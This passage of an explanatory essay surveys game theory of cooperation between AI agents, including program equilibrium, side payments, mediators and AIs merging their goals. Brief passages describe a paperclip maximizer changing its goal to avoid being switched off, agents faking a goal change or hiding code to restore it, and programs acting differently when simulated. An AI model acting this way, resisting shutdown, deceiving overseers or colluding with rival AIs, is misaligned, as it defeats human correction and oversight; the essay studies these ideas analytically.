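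A simple way to impose such a limit is to have each seller act through a machine with a fixed number of internal states, which changes state depending on what its rival did. Grim trigger needs two states, one for holding and one for cutting. Holding for 99 rounds and cutting in the 100th takes 100 states, because the machine must count the rounds. If both sellers' machines have at most 99 states, the latest either can make its first cut is round 99. Against grim trigger, that cut would gain the seller 1 in round 99 and lose it 2 in round 100, so its best reply is to hold throughout.

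With one more state, a seller could cut in the last round, and a rival that foresaw this would want to cut earlier, so this simple equilibrium would fail. In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Neyman showed that cooperation can survive in long games even between machines with more states than there are rounds, provided that the limit on at least one machine's states grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. But the equilibria are rather contrived, because to stop a large machine from counting rounds, its rival has to make it use its memory for something else, such as reproducing a long pattern of moves. It is hard to imagine a superintelligence that cannot keep track of how many rounds are left.

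*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) offers a different explanation. It shows that cooperation can be rational if the players are not certain of each other's options, motives or behaviour. If A thinks there is a small chance that B will cooperate with anyone who cooperates with it, A would do well to cooperate for a while. Even if B is not that kind of player, it would do well to cooperate too, so that A continues to think it might be.

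Fudenberg and Maskin have a similar proof that applies to the sellers' table. Suppose each seller thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival is a machine that follows grim trigger to the end. Suppose also that N rounds are left and neither seller has cut its price.

1. If A cuts now, it reveals that it is an ordinary profit seeker. It earns at most 4 in this round and 1 in each of the remaining N − 1.
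2. If A holds and B is the machine, A can earn 3 in all N rounds.
3. If A holds and B is ordinary, the worst that can happen is that A earns 0 now and 1 in each later round.

Holding is the better choice if 0.01 × (2N + 1) is more than 4, which is true when at least 200 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, two ordinary sellers can therefore hold their prices for at least the first 9,800, even though both know when the game will end and each is 99 per cent sure that the other will undercut it eventually. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller) tested the model of Kreps and colleagues on people and found that it appears to predict their behaviour well.

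These results suggest that more intelligence doesn't always help, because agents that could count every round and read each other's motives perfectly would lose both of these routes to cooperation. But they would need to remove nearly all doubt. Even if the chance of meeting the machine is only one in a million, it is rational not to undercut while about two million rounds remain. Agents that traded a thousand times a second would get through that many rounds in about half an hour.

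The outcome depends on the kind of doubt players have about a rival's motives, as well as the amount. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that changing the odd motive a player suspects, while keeping it just as unlikely, can support any outcome that the folk theorem allows. Such doubt therefore makes cooperation possible in a finite game but doesn't guarantee it.

### Price wars without a cheat

Grim trigger works only if B can tell that A has cut. Clarke (1983) cites the economist George Stigler's 1964 point that what looks like cheating may just be unusual data. A seller that loses customers may have a dishonest rival or may have had a bad month.

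*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel can cooperate even when its firms can't see one another's output. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which falls when another firm secretly sells too much but also when demand is weak. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays above a certain level. When it drops below, they compete fiercely for a while and then go back to cooperating.

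To adapt the sellers' table, suppose cheating always produces a low market price, but weak demand also produces one in one round out of ten. Let 3 be each seller's average profit when both cooperate, including rounds with weak demand. The sellers agree to follow every low price with one round of price war. A seller that cheats gains 1 but raises the chance of a war from 10 to 100 per cent. For a very patient seller, the extra risk reduces later profits by about 1.6, so it doesn't cheat. Cooperation requires a discount factor of at least about 0.59, compared with 1/3 when cheating is visible.

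So neither seller ever cheats, but they fight a price war in one round out of eleven on average and earn about 2.8 each instead of 3. When a war begins, both know that weak demand caused the low price. They have to fight anyway, because if they skipped the war whenever they were confident that the other had been honest, cheating would go unpunished. Permanent retaliation would be worse, since the first spell of weak demand, which comes after ten rounds on average, would end cooperation for good.

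Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If B needs ten rounds to discover a cut, A collects 4 in each of them before the price war starts, and the threshold in the standard table rises from 1/3 to about 0.9. Very capable agents would probably be better than people at telling cheating from a bad month. They would also be better at hiding their own cheating, so it isn't obvious whether greater ability on both sides would make undercutting more or less likely.

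### Agents that learn about each other

The calculations above assume that agents already have an idea of how their rivals will behave. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, asked what happens if agents have to learn this by playing. Each player in an endlessly repeated game knows its own payoffs and starts with some beliefs about its opponent's strategy. It updates these beliefs by the rules of probability as it watches the opponent, and always chooses what is best given its current beliefs. Each player's beliefs must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategy its opponent is really using. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players will then eventually predict each other's play accurately and play, at least approximately, a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

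The condition is hard to meet because A's strategy depends on its beliefs about B, whose strategy depends on its beliefs about A. If each predicts the other by simulating it, A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end. Meeting the condition requires a broad set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are unsure which strategy in the set they face. For a long time, theorists knew only small sets with this property.

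One of these sets consists of versions of grim trigger with a built-in stopping date. Each version holds until its date or until the rival cuts, and cuts from then on. If A thinks B will probably cut for the first time in round 20, A's best reply may be to start cutting in round 19, which is another strategy in the set. The example no longer works if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which holds first and then copies the rival's last move, because the best replies then fall outside the set.

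Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) construct a much larger set in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. It contains every strategy that a computer program could follow, along with the best replies of agents that are uncertain among them all. To stop the endless simulation, they give every agent access to an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Such a program might ask which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, which would make any fixed answer false. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in such cases, so each output has a probability of one half and neither answer is false. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely but can't reproduce it exactly.

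Leike and colleagues also allow for agents that don't know what game they are in. Ordinary Bayesian agents, which always take the action that looks best given their beliefs, can then get stuck with a poor strategy. Suppose two agents each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match and the second if they differ. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads, so it wins only a third of the time. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. It never tries this because it began with a strong belief that any change would make it lose every later round, and without trying it never gathers the evidence that would correct that belief.

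The remedy is Thompson sampling, which makes the agent explore. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, choosing more likely ones more often, acts for a time as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that agents using this method converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even one they don't know at the start. In that equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its own strategy.

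In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and don't explore at random. They supplied the missing proof. In their construction, all the players share one reflective oracle, which gives them a single consistent account of how everyone's beliefs fit together. Rivals built by different companies might not share one.

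None of these proofs shows that the agents will stop undercutting each other. Leike states in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that his convergence result does not imply cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on the agents' initial beliefs and on chance, which is one reason researchers also run experiments with pricing algorithms. In the grim-trigger example, Bayesian sellers either hold their prices forever or reach a point after which both always cut. Two sellers that initially trust each other can earn 3 each in every round. Two equally intelligent sellers that are initially suspicious may soon earn 1 each, and by then each will correctly expect the other to cut.

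## Can agents stop undercutting by binding themselves or changing their goals?

Two suspicious sellers may keep cutting prices forever because neither has seen a reason to expect the other to stop. They could avoid this if each bound itself in some way before setting its price, and that might work even if they met only once.

### Paying a rival to hold its price

Suppose each seller signs a binding contract to pay the other 1.1 if the other holds its price. The standard table then becomes:

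| | B holds | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1.1, 2.9 |
| **A cuts** | 2.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

If both hold, the two payments cancel out and each seller keeps its 3. If only A cuts, it earns 4 but owes B 1.1, which leaves 2.9. A now does better by holding whether B holds (3 against 2.9) or cuts (1.1 against 1), so holding is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because a seller gains 1 by cutting.

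But the sellers also have to want to sign these particular contracts. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, showed that agents who can promise each other payments do not always reach an efficient outcome, even if contracts cost nothing and the agents know all the payoffs. An agent can use a promise to reward cooperation, but it can also use one to commit itself to aggression.

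For example, suppose a lone cutter earns 5 instead of 4 and the rest of the original table stays the same. Payments of 2.1 would now make holding dominant. But suppose B offers this payment while A instead promises to pay B 5 whenever A holds, and 1.1 if B holds while A cuts. Holding would cost A so much that it will certainly cut. B would then earn 1 by cutting and 1.1 by holding, so it holds. A ends up with 3.9 instead of 3.

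B can try the same trick, but if both sellers do, both cut their prices and earn 1. B can't protect itself by offering A a cleverer deal, because A can always add a promise to pay back whatever B offers. So no pair of promises that gives each seller 3 is an equilibrium. In the standard table, the trick would earn A only 2.9 instead of 3, so the friendly contracts still work, but they would fail if a lone cutter earned more than 4.

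*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the tactic with the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other. One driver binds itself to pay a ruinous sum if it swerves while the other goes straight, which forces the other to swerve.

Their remedy is to limit how much an agent can promise at once. The agents make small public pledges in successive rounds, and a new round begins only if everyone agrees. They may pledge to destroy money as well as to pay it to each other. The sellers could use these pledges to raise the fine for cutting alone by 0.1 per round until it reaches 2.1. A lone cutter would then keep only 2.9 of its 5, less than the 3 it would earn by holding alongside its rival. If either seller departs from the plan, the pledging ends and both cut. One round's pledge is too small to change that outcome, so the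 seller that departed would earn 1 instead of 3.

Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, agents can use small pledges to reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves everyone better off than the equilibrium they started from. They compare this to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is ever exposed to attack. Taking turns may also help, since *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers allow more of a certain kind of efficiency than simultaneous offers do.

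All these schemes need someone who can make the sellers pay. Once both have set their prices in a one-shot game, A gains nothing by handing over the 1.1, so without an enforcer it will keep the money. B can foresee this, so the sellers again face the payoffs in the original table. Human firms can take their contracts to court, but in most countries a court would refuse to enforce an agreement to keep prices up and might well punish both firms. Agents without a court could deposit the money in advance with a third party that neither could rob or bribe.

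### Handing over the choice

A third party could also set the prices itself. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied mediators that act for any agent that asks them to, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. An agent can always decline and act for itself. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how such a mediator can resolve a prisoner's dilemma. If both sellers sign up, it holds the price for both. If only one signs up, it cuts that seller's price. With the standard payoffs, the sellers then face this table:

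| | B signs up | B holds | B cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A signs up** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A holds** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Signing up never earns A less than holding or cutting its price on its own, and it earns A more if B signs up too. The mediator needs the rule for a lone client because, if it held the price for every client, B would stay out, cut its own price and earn 4.

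Ivanov and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they trained mediators and agents together by trial and error. When a mediator was trained only to raise total rewards, agents sometimes refused to sign up or exploited those that had. The researchers fixed this by also training the mediator to make signing up worthwhile for each agent. They report a result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that in symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, some mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff with everyone signing up voluntarily.

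This mediator doesn't have to collect debts, but it must actually control its clients' prices. If A could sign up and then secretly offer customers a discount, A would earn 4 while the mediator kept B's price fixed. The sellers must also trust the mediator to follow its rule, and a superintelligent client might be able to corrupt a less capable mediator.

### Promises that depend on the other's promise

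The sellers could manage without a mediator if each could bind itself to a rule that depends on the other's rule. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who play a prisoner's dilemma through their lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer.

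If A and B let such lawyers set their prices, hiring a flexible one would have the same results as signing up with the mediator. Two flexible lawyers would hold their prices, and each seller would earn 3. If A then switched to a tough lawyer, B's lawyer would cut its price too, and A would earn 1. The sellers don't need to meet again for this to work, because B's lawyer retaliates in the same round, whereas in the repeated game B had to wait until the next one.

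Rules of this kind can easily fail to determine an outcome. If both sellers promise to do whatever the other does, they could both hold their prices or both cut them, and nothing determines which. If one promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their promises. Two shops also couldn't both keep a promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. The lawyers avoid this problem because each responds to what kind of lawyer the other is, which is settled before either acts.

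Some shops already make a workable promise of this sort when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. If B has promised this, cutting its price earns A 1 instead of 4, because B's price falls too. Kalai and colleagues note that such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for all the sellers. Customers enforce the promise by asking for the lower price whenever they find one, even though the promise leaves them paying more.

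The general theorem is that two players in a one-shot game can reach the same payoffs as patient players in a repeated game if they have a rich enough set of such devices. For A and B, these payoffs include the lopsided split of 3.5 and 1.5. To settle on a mixture of the four cells, they need a lottery that neither can rig. Each picks a number between 0 and 1, and the part of their sum after the decimal point decides the outcome. If either player picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does.

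With so many possible outcomes, the two players must also choose devices that fit together, as a buyer and a seller must pick the same contract from a large stack. Somebody also has to supply the devices, which Kalai and colleagues describe as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, which extends the approach to players with private information, likewise treats them as abstract objects. In practice, A must be able to see that B's lawyer is flexible, and B must be unable to replace or overrule the lawyer at the last moment. If B could secretly send a tough lawyer instead, A's lawyer would hold and B would earn 4. Computer programs that read each other's code might meet these conditions.

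### Hiring someone with different aims

An owner can also bind itself by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) found that an owner who competes with other firms and wants only profit will generally not pay its manager for profit alone, because the manager's incentives also affect what rival managers do.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 30 minus their total output. Managers who maximise profit produce 10 each, and each firm earns 100. Now suppose A's owner gives its manager a bonus for sales, and B's owner knows it. A's manager will produce more, so B's manager does best to produce less. With the right bonus, A produces 15 and B 7.5, which earns A 112.5 and B about 56. But B's owner can offer a bonus too. When each owner has chosen the best bonus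 given the other's, the firms produce 12 each and earn 72, less than the 100 each would have earned if neither owner could commit its manager to a bonus.

The effect reverses when firms set prices for products that differ somewhat. Owners then pay managers less than the full profit on an extra sale, so the managers are reluctant to cut prices. If firm B knows that firm A's manager is reluctant to cut prices, B's best reply is to charge more as well, and both firms gain. Whether delegation makes competition fiercer or milder therefore depends on the market.

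A soft manager would not help the two sellers in the standard table, because B would cut anyway and A would earn nothing. Delegation stops the undercutting only if the manager treats different rivals differently, as the flexible lawyer does.

Rivals must also know how a manager is paid. If A's owner can secretly change the contract, B has little reason to respond to the published version. Kalai and colleagues report that economists have disagreed about whether delegation that rivals can't observe changes the outcome at all.

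### Rewriting one's own goal

Instead of hiring somebody, an AI agent might be able to change what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that an AGI could have good reason to change its utility function, which is a formula for how much it values each possible outcome. For example, an agent that wants only paperclips might get more of them by giving itself a different goal.

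In their opening story, programmers worry that their paperclip maximizer will become dangerous and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but both sides know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to weigh paperclips and the programmers' wishes equally, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

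Keeping the old goal while behaving as the new one requires would not work if the programmers can see the agent's goal and base their decision on it. Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent will usually want to change its goal only if it cares how others treat it, they can at least partly observe the goal, and the change leads to a better result by the standard of the old goal. An agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change its goal.

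In the two-seller example, changing one seller's goal is not enough. If both gave half weight to each other's profit, both would hold and each would make a profit of 3. If only A did, B would cut and A would get 0. If neither did, each would get 1. These payoffs match the original table, so the sellers would face the same dilemma over goals as over prices. To escape it, A would have to care about B's profit only if B had made the same conditional change. Miller and colleagues imagine AGIs that use their utility functions to signal that they intend to cooperate with others that send the same signal.

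A well-known counterargument is that an advanced agent will try to protect its goal. A paperclip maximizer that considers wanting thumbtacks instead will judge the change by how many paperclips it would produce, and will usually expect fewer. Miller and colleagues accept this reasoning, but they point out that changing its goal can produce more paperclips when other agents would reward the change. They see this as an exception to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because the goal an agent ends up with could depend on its intelligence and its surroundings.

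Changing goals can still turn out badly by the standard of an agent's original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each gives half weight to both products. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. Giving in serves their shared goal better than fighting, because peace will yield so many extra thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximizer has agreed, in two voluntary steps, to work against paperclips.

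It could have guarded against this by refusing any later change that would be worse for paperclips. But such a safeguard can make its partner trust it less, because the partner wants to be sure that the new concern for thumbtacks is permanent. An agent would do even better if it could convince others that it had changed when it hadn't, or hide a program that would later restore the old goal. Other agents will anticipate both tricks and demand evidence that is hard to fake.

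One agent could show another its code, or both could submit to a program that inspects the code and reveals only the goal. An agent's behaviour would also give some evidence of its goal, since hiding a goal for a long time means acting against it. Miller and colleagues expect many agents to adopt goals that are easy to verify. They add that the ability to rewrite goals could weaken ordinary trust. An agent that broke a promise could later make itself visibly honest and find new partners, so it would have less to lose by cheating.

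Changing goals to escape one kind of undercutting could start another, because agents might compete over how much of their goals to give up. All else equal, an agent would prefer an ally that gives 51 per cent weight to not betraying its friends over one that gives 50. If agents need allies to survive, each gains by giving up slightly more than its peers, until all of them have given up nearly everything they originally wanted. They would be better off agreeing on a limit, but each would be tempted to exceed it in secret.

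### One successor for two goals

Two agents could go further and replace themselves with a single successor. Suppose one AI wants only red paperclips, another wants only blue ones, and there is enough metal for 100 paperclips. If they fight, the war will destroy a fifth of the metal, and the red one has a 70 per cent chance of winning the rest. It would get 56 red clips on average, and its rival would get 24 blue ones. If they instead build a successor that makes 70 red clips and 30 blue ones, both do better. Some writers call such a deal a values handshake.

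Merging would also solve the two sellers' problem. A firm that owned both could choose any of the four cells in the table, so it would pick the one worth 6 in total and would need no contract with a rival.

The successor's goal needs careful design. Suppose it valued each red clip at 0.7 and each blue clip at 0.3 and added up the values. It would use all the metal for red clips, because every piece is worth more that way, and the blue side would get nothing. A goal that added paperclips and thumbtacks with equal weights would produce only whichever took fewer resources to make. The goal must either fix the shares or make each further clip of one colour count for less. For example, a successor that maximised the number of red clips to the power 0.7 times the number of blue clips to the power 0.3 would split 100 clips into exactly 70 red and 30 blue. A compromise product might be better still.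 If each side valued a purple clip at 0.8 of a clip in its own colour, 100 purple clips would be worth 80 to each side.

Once the two AIs agree on a goal, they still have to build the successor and give it control. Both must check the design, since either could hide a preference for its own colour that would emerge later. They must also hand over their metal and factories, and whichever does so first is exposed until the other follows. Handing over a little at a time would reduce that risk, as small pledges did for the sellers. Each also needs good evidence that the other has not kept a secret stock of metal or a copy of itself. After a complete handover, nobody needs to enforce the deal, because neither of the original agents is left to break it. Until then, they need an outside enforcer or some way to make each step safe.

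Sceptics expect rival AIs to fail at this because each would suspect the other of scheming to get everything, just as two hostile superpowers can't simply sign a contract that guarantees peace. Optimists reply that AIs, unlike people, could prove what they intend by opening themselves to inspection. That would help most if an AI's goal were written in its code. But a neural network stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical settings, and researchers can't yet reliably read a goal from them. Two neural networks would need much better inspection methods before either could safely hand over its metal.

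## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate in a single game?

Computer programs could replace the flexible lawyers, who hold the price only when they face each other. Suppose A and B each submit a program to set their prices for them. Each program receives the other's source code (the text of its instructions), and then the two programs set the prices once.

B's program reads A's program before it sets B's price, so A can get a different price from B by submitting a different program. The argument for cutting therefore loses its first premise, that nothing A does changes whether B holds or cuts. As with the lawyers, neither seller may overrule its program afterwards. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither seller can gain by submitting a different one.

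### A program that recognizes its copy

The simplest cooperative program holds the price if the rival's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise cuts it. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz returned to it in 2004. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2011) credits Howard with the concept of program equilibrium and Tennenholtz with developing it formally. The program can rebuild its own text while it runs, using a standard programming trick called quining, so it doesn't have to store a complete copy, which would make it longer than itself.

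If both sellers submit this program, both hold and earn 3. If A submits anything else, B's program cuts, and A earns at most 1. So neither seller can gain by switching.

An extra space in one program is enough to prevent cooperation. If two companies write the same rule with different variable names, their programs will undercut each other, although each would have cooperated with its own copy. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but could include only those they had thought of.

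### Proving that the rival will hold

Barasz, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what a rival's code does rather than how it is written. Their *FairBot* searches for a mathematical proof that the rival's program will hold when playing against it. FairBot holds if it finds a proof and cuts otherwise.

No rival can exploit FairBot if FairBot's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. FairBot holds only after proving that the rival will hold, so a seller that submits it never earns 0. Against FairBot, a program earns at most 1 by cutting and at most 3 by holding. So if two FairBots hold against each other, neither seller can gain by switching to another program.

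Both programs do hold, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This isn't obvious, because A's FairBot holds if it can prove that B's will, which depends on whether B's can prove that A's will, and so on. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report putting a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent expected the search for a proof to fail and the programs to cut.

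Löb's theorem is about statements of the form "if X is provable, then X is true". A proof system that covers arithmetic can't generally prove such statements about its own proofs, even though they may seem trivial. Löb showed that if the system can prove one of these statements, it can also prove X.

Let X be the statement that both FairBots hold.

1. Suppose X is provable.
2. Then there is a proof that A's program holds and a proof that B's program holds.
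3. A's program finds the proof about B's and therefore holds. B's program finds the proof about A's and also holds.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can establish it.
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.
6. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both hold.

Critch and colleagues outline why step 5 is legitimate, even though step 1 only supposed that X was provable. Logicians can construct a sentence, S, that means "if S is provable, then both programs hold". Suppose S is provable. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that S is provable. From these two facts it can prove that both programs hold, and by step 4 they do hold. So if S is provable, both programs hold, which is what S means. The argument has therefore proved S, and since S is provable, both programs hold.

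The same method can't prove that both FairBots cut. Suppose there were a proof that B's program cuts. To conclude that A's program would cut too, the system would have to rule out there also being a proof that B's program holds. That means proving that the system never contradicts itself, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do.

Since FairBot doesn't depend on the exact wording of the other agent's code, it can cooperate with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system.

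### Not being too fair

A seller that wants only profit could do better than FairBot. If a rival's program always holds, FairBot proves this and holds too, which earns 3 when cutting would have earned 4. *PrudentBot* corrects this by holding only if it can prove both that the rival will hold against it and that the rival would cut against a program that always cuts.

| Rival's program | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
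|---|---|---|
| Always holds | 3 | 4 |
| Always cuts | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 |

A program that always holds can be exploited, but FairBot and PrudentBot can't, because each holds only after proving that its rival will.

The second test needs a slightly stronger proof system, one that assumes FairBot's proof system is consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot can't show that FairBot's search for a proof would fail against a program that always cuts, so it can't show that FairBot would cut against that program.

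Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's choice to defect against programs that always cooperate with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate into something worse but won't, so in a sense it is cooperating, yet nobody would return the favor by infecting their friends. An agent with a simple fixed goal would have no more reason to reward a rival whose program cooperates no matter what.

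No program, including PrudentBot, is best against every rival. A rival could submit a program that holds only against programs that would hold against one that always cuts. This would reward the behavior that PrudentBot punishes. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such programs to arise naturally.

### Searches that have to stop

A real program can't search for a proof forever. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch and colleagues apply it to a program that checks every possible text of up to *k* characters and cuts unless one of them is a proof that the rival will hold. If *k* is large enough, two such programs hold against each other.

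A trusting program has the opposite default. It holds unless it finds a proof that its rival will cut, so it cuts only against programs that really do cut. Yet if *k* is large, two trusting programs cut against each other. A short proof that both will cut would make both cut, so by Critch's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it. Trusting programs therefore earn 1 each when paired, compared with 3 each for suspicious programs.

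The trusting program can also be exploited when *k* is small. If it can read only 10 characters of proof, it can't even prove that a program whose only instruction is to cut will cut, so it holds and earns 0.

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question for one proof system. The two programs are identical except that "hold" and "cut" are swapped throughout. In this proof system, swapping the two words in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the programs must take opposite actions. The suspicious program can't hold, because the trusting program would then exploit it. So for every *k*, the suspicious program cuts and earns 4, while the trusting program holds and earns 0.

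Another program holds if it can prove "if I hold, my rival will hold". Critch and colleagues show that two of these programs also hold against each other, although they might seem bound to wait for each other indefinitely.

Checking every text in alphabetical order would take far too long, since the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. But Critch and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs start with the proof that two suspicious programs will both hold, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only with programs of the type the proof covers, so there is a trade-off between speed and the variety of rivals a program can handle.

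### Running the rival's program

A program could also run its rival's code and copy the resulting action. If both programs do this, they run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this with a program that, with a small probability ε, holds without running the rival's code. Otherwise, it runs the code and copies the rival's action.

When both sellers use these programs, A's may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on. Each program stops the chain with probability ε, so the chain contains 1/ε programs on average. The last program holds, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so both sellers' programs hold and each seller earns 3.

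Suppose instead that A submits a program that always cuts. B's program holds with probability ε, which gives A 4. Otherwise it runs A's program, sees that it cuts and cuts too, which gives A 1. On average A earns

4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

This is less than 3 as long as ε is less than 2/3. If ε is 0.01, always cutting earns A only 1.03.

Cutting some of the time doesn't help either. If A's program cuts with probability *q*, A gains *q* on average from its own cuts. But B's program then cuts with probability (1 − ε)*q*, and each of those cuts reduces A's profit by 3. A's average profit is 3 − (2 − 3ε)*q*, so any cutting lowers A's profit when ε is below 2/3. This argument assumes that A's program can't tell whether it is setting a real price or running inside B's program. If it could tell, it would hold its price in the simulation and cut in the market.

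Unlike FairBot, this program can be exploited, but only with probability ε. A smaller ε reduces the risk but lengthens the chain, which averages 100 programs when ε is 0.01. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions potentially long running times among the method's difficulties.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat in the repeated game. The chance of running another program, 1 − ε, plays the role of the discount factor. Since ε must be below 2/3, this chance must be above 1/3, the same threshold as for two sellers that meet repeatedly. In effect, the programs play a repeated game in simulation before they set their single real price.

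The proving and simulating programs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022) discusses this case in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. A proof that FairBot cooperates would therefore also prove that the simulating program cooperates, which is what FairBot needs to prove before it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, a proof that FairBot cooperates exists.

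Simulation is harder with three or more sellers. If each program separately decides whether to run each of its two rivals, it starts 2 − 2ε new programs on average. That is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the process may never end. Running only one rival, chosen at random, can make it unclear who cheated. Seller 2's program may cut its price in the simulation because it cheats, or because it is responding to an earlier cut by seller 3's program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve both problems in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list fixes how many rounds they simulate, so the process ends and each program can identify who cut in which round.

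### Too many equilibria

Letting agents read each other's code adds better equilibria, but mutual undercutting is still an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always undercuts, A can do no better than to submit one too.

Programs that read each other's code can also sustain unequal outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs that make any random choices independently, and it allows a split of 3.5 for A and 1.5 for B. To reach it, each seller's program could check that the other's matches an exact text. If both match, B's program holds its price, and A's holds or cuts with equal probability. If either program doesn't match, the other seller's program cuts. B would prefer an equal split, but if it alone changes its program, it will earn at most 1.

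The sellers must therefore still settle on one of many pairs of programs. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like theirs don't solve the coordination or bargaining problem that players face in games with several good outcomes.

Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibrium would emerge if successful programs spread. Using eight programs and payoffs that were each 1 lower than in the standard table, they found three groups of equilibria. Everybody held in the first group and everybody cut in the second. In the third, both players chose among programs at random, and both held 11 times out of 18. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every random starting mixture they tried ended with everyone holding. With ten programs, this happened 97.5 per cent of the time.

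That result is encouraging, but it depends on which programs the researchers included. Two superintelligences that meet once also can't rely on poor programs gradually dying out of a population. Each has to predict which program the other will submit.

### Would real agents show their code?

Hotz knew about the work on FairBot when he said that superintelligences could not solve the one-shot dilemma. He expects advanced AIs to look like "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside neural networks, rather than formal systems. He can't see how practical agents would prove things about each other.

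Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results meant that sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They had assumed a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impossibly long computations. Cooper and colleagues agree that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will do. They propose simulation instead, since one agent can run another's network without understanding it.

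But A would have to hand over its network first, and Hotz says his source code is the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with. This worry is reasonable, because B could run A's network in private as often as it liked, looking for mistakes to exploit or for A's secrets.

One reply is that the sellers don't have to reveal their own code. Each can write a small, separate program for this one deal, and a neutral computer can run the two programs together and disclose only the prices. The sellers themselves can stay inscrutable, and even humans could use this method. The sellers also have a reason to make their programs easy to understand because, as Critch and colleagues point out, a cautious program won't hold its price against code too tangled for it to analyse, even if that code would have cooperated. FairBot's rule is short and contains no secrets, so this reply answers both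 of Hotz's objections.

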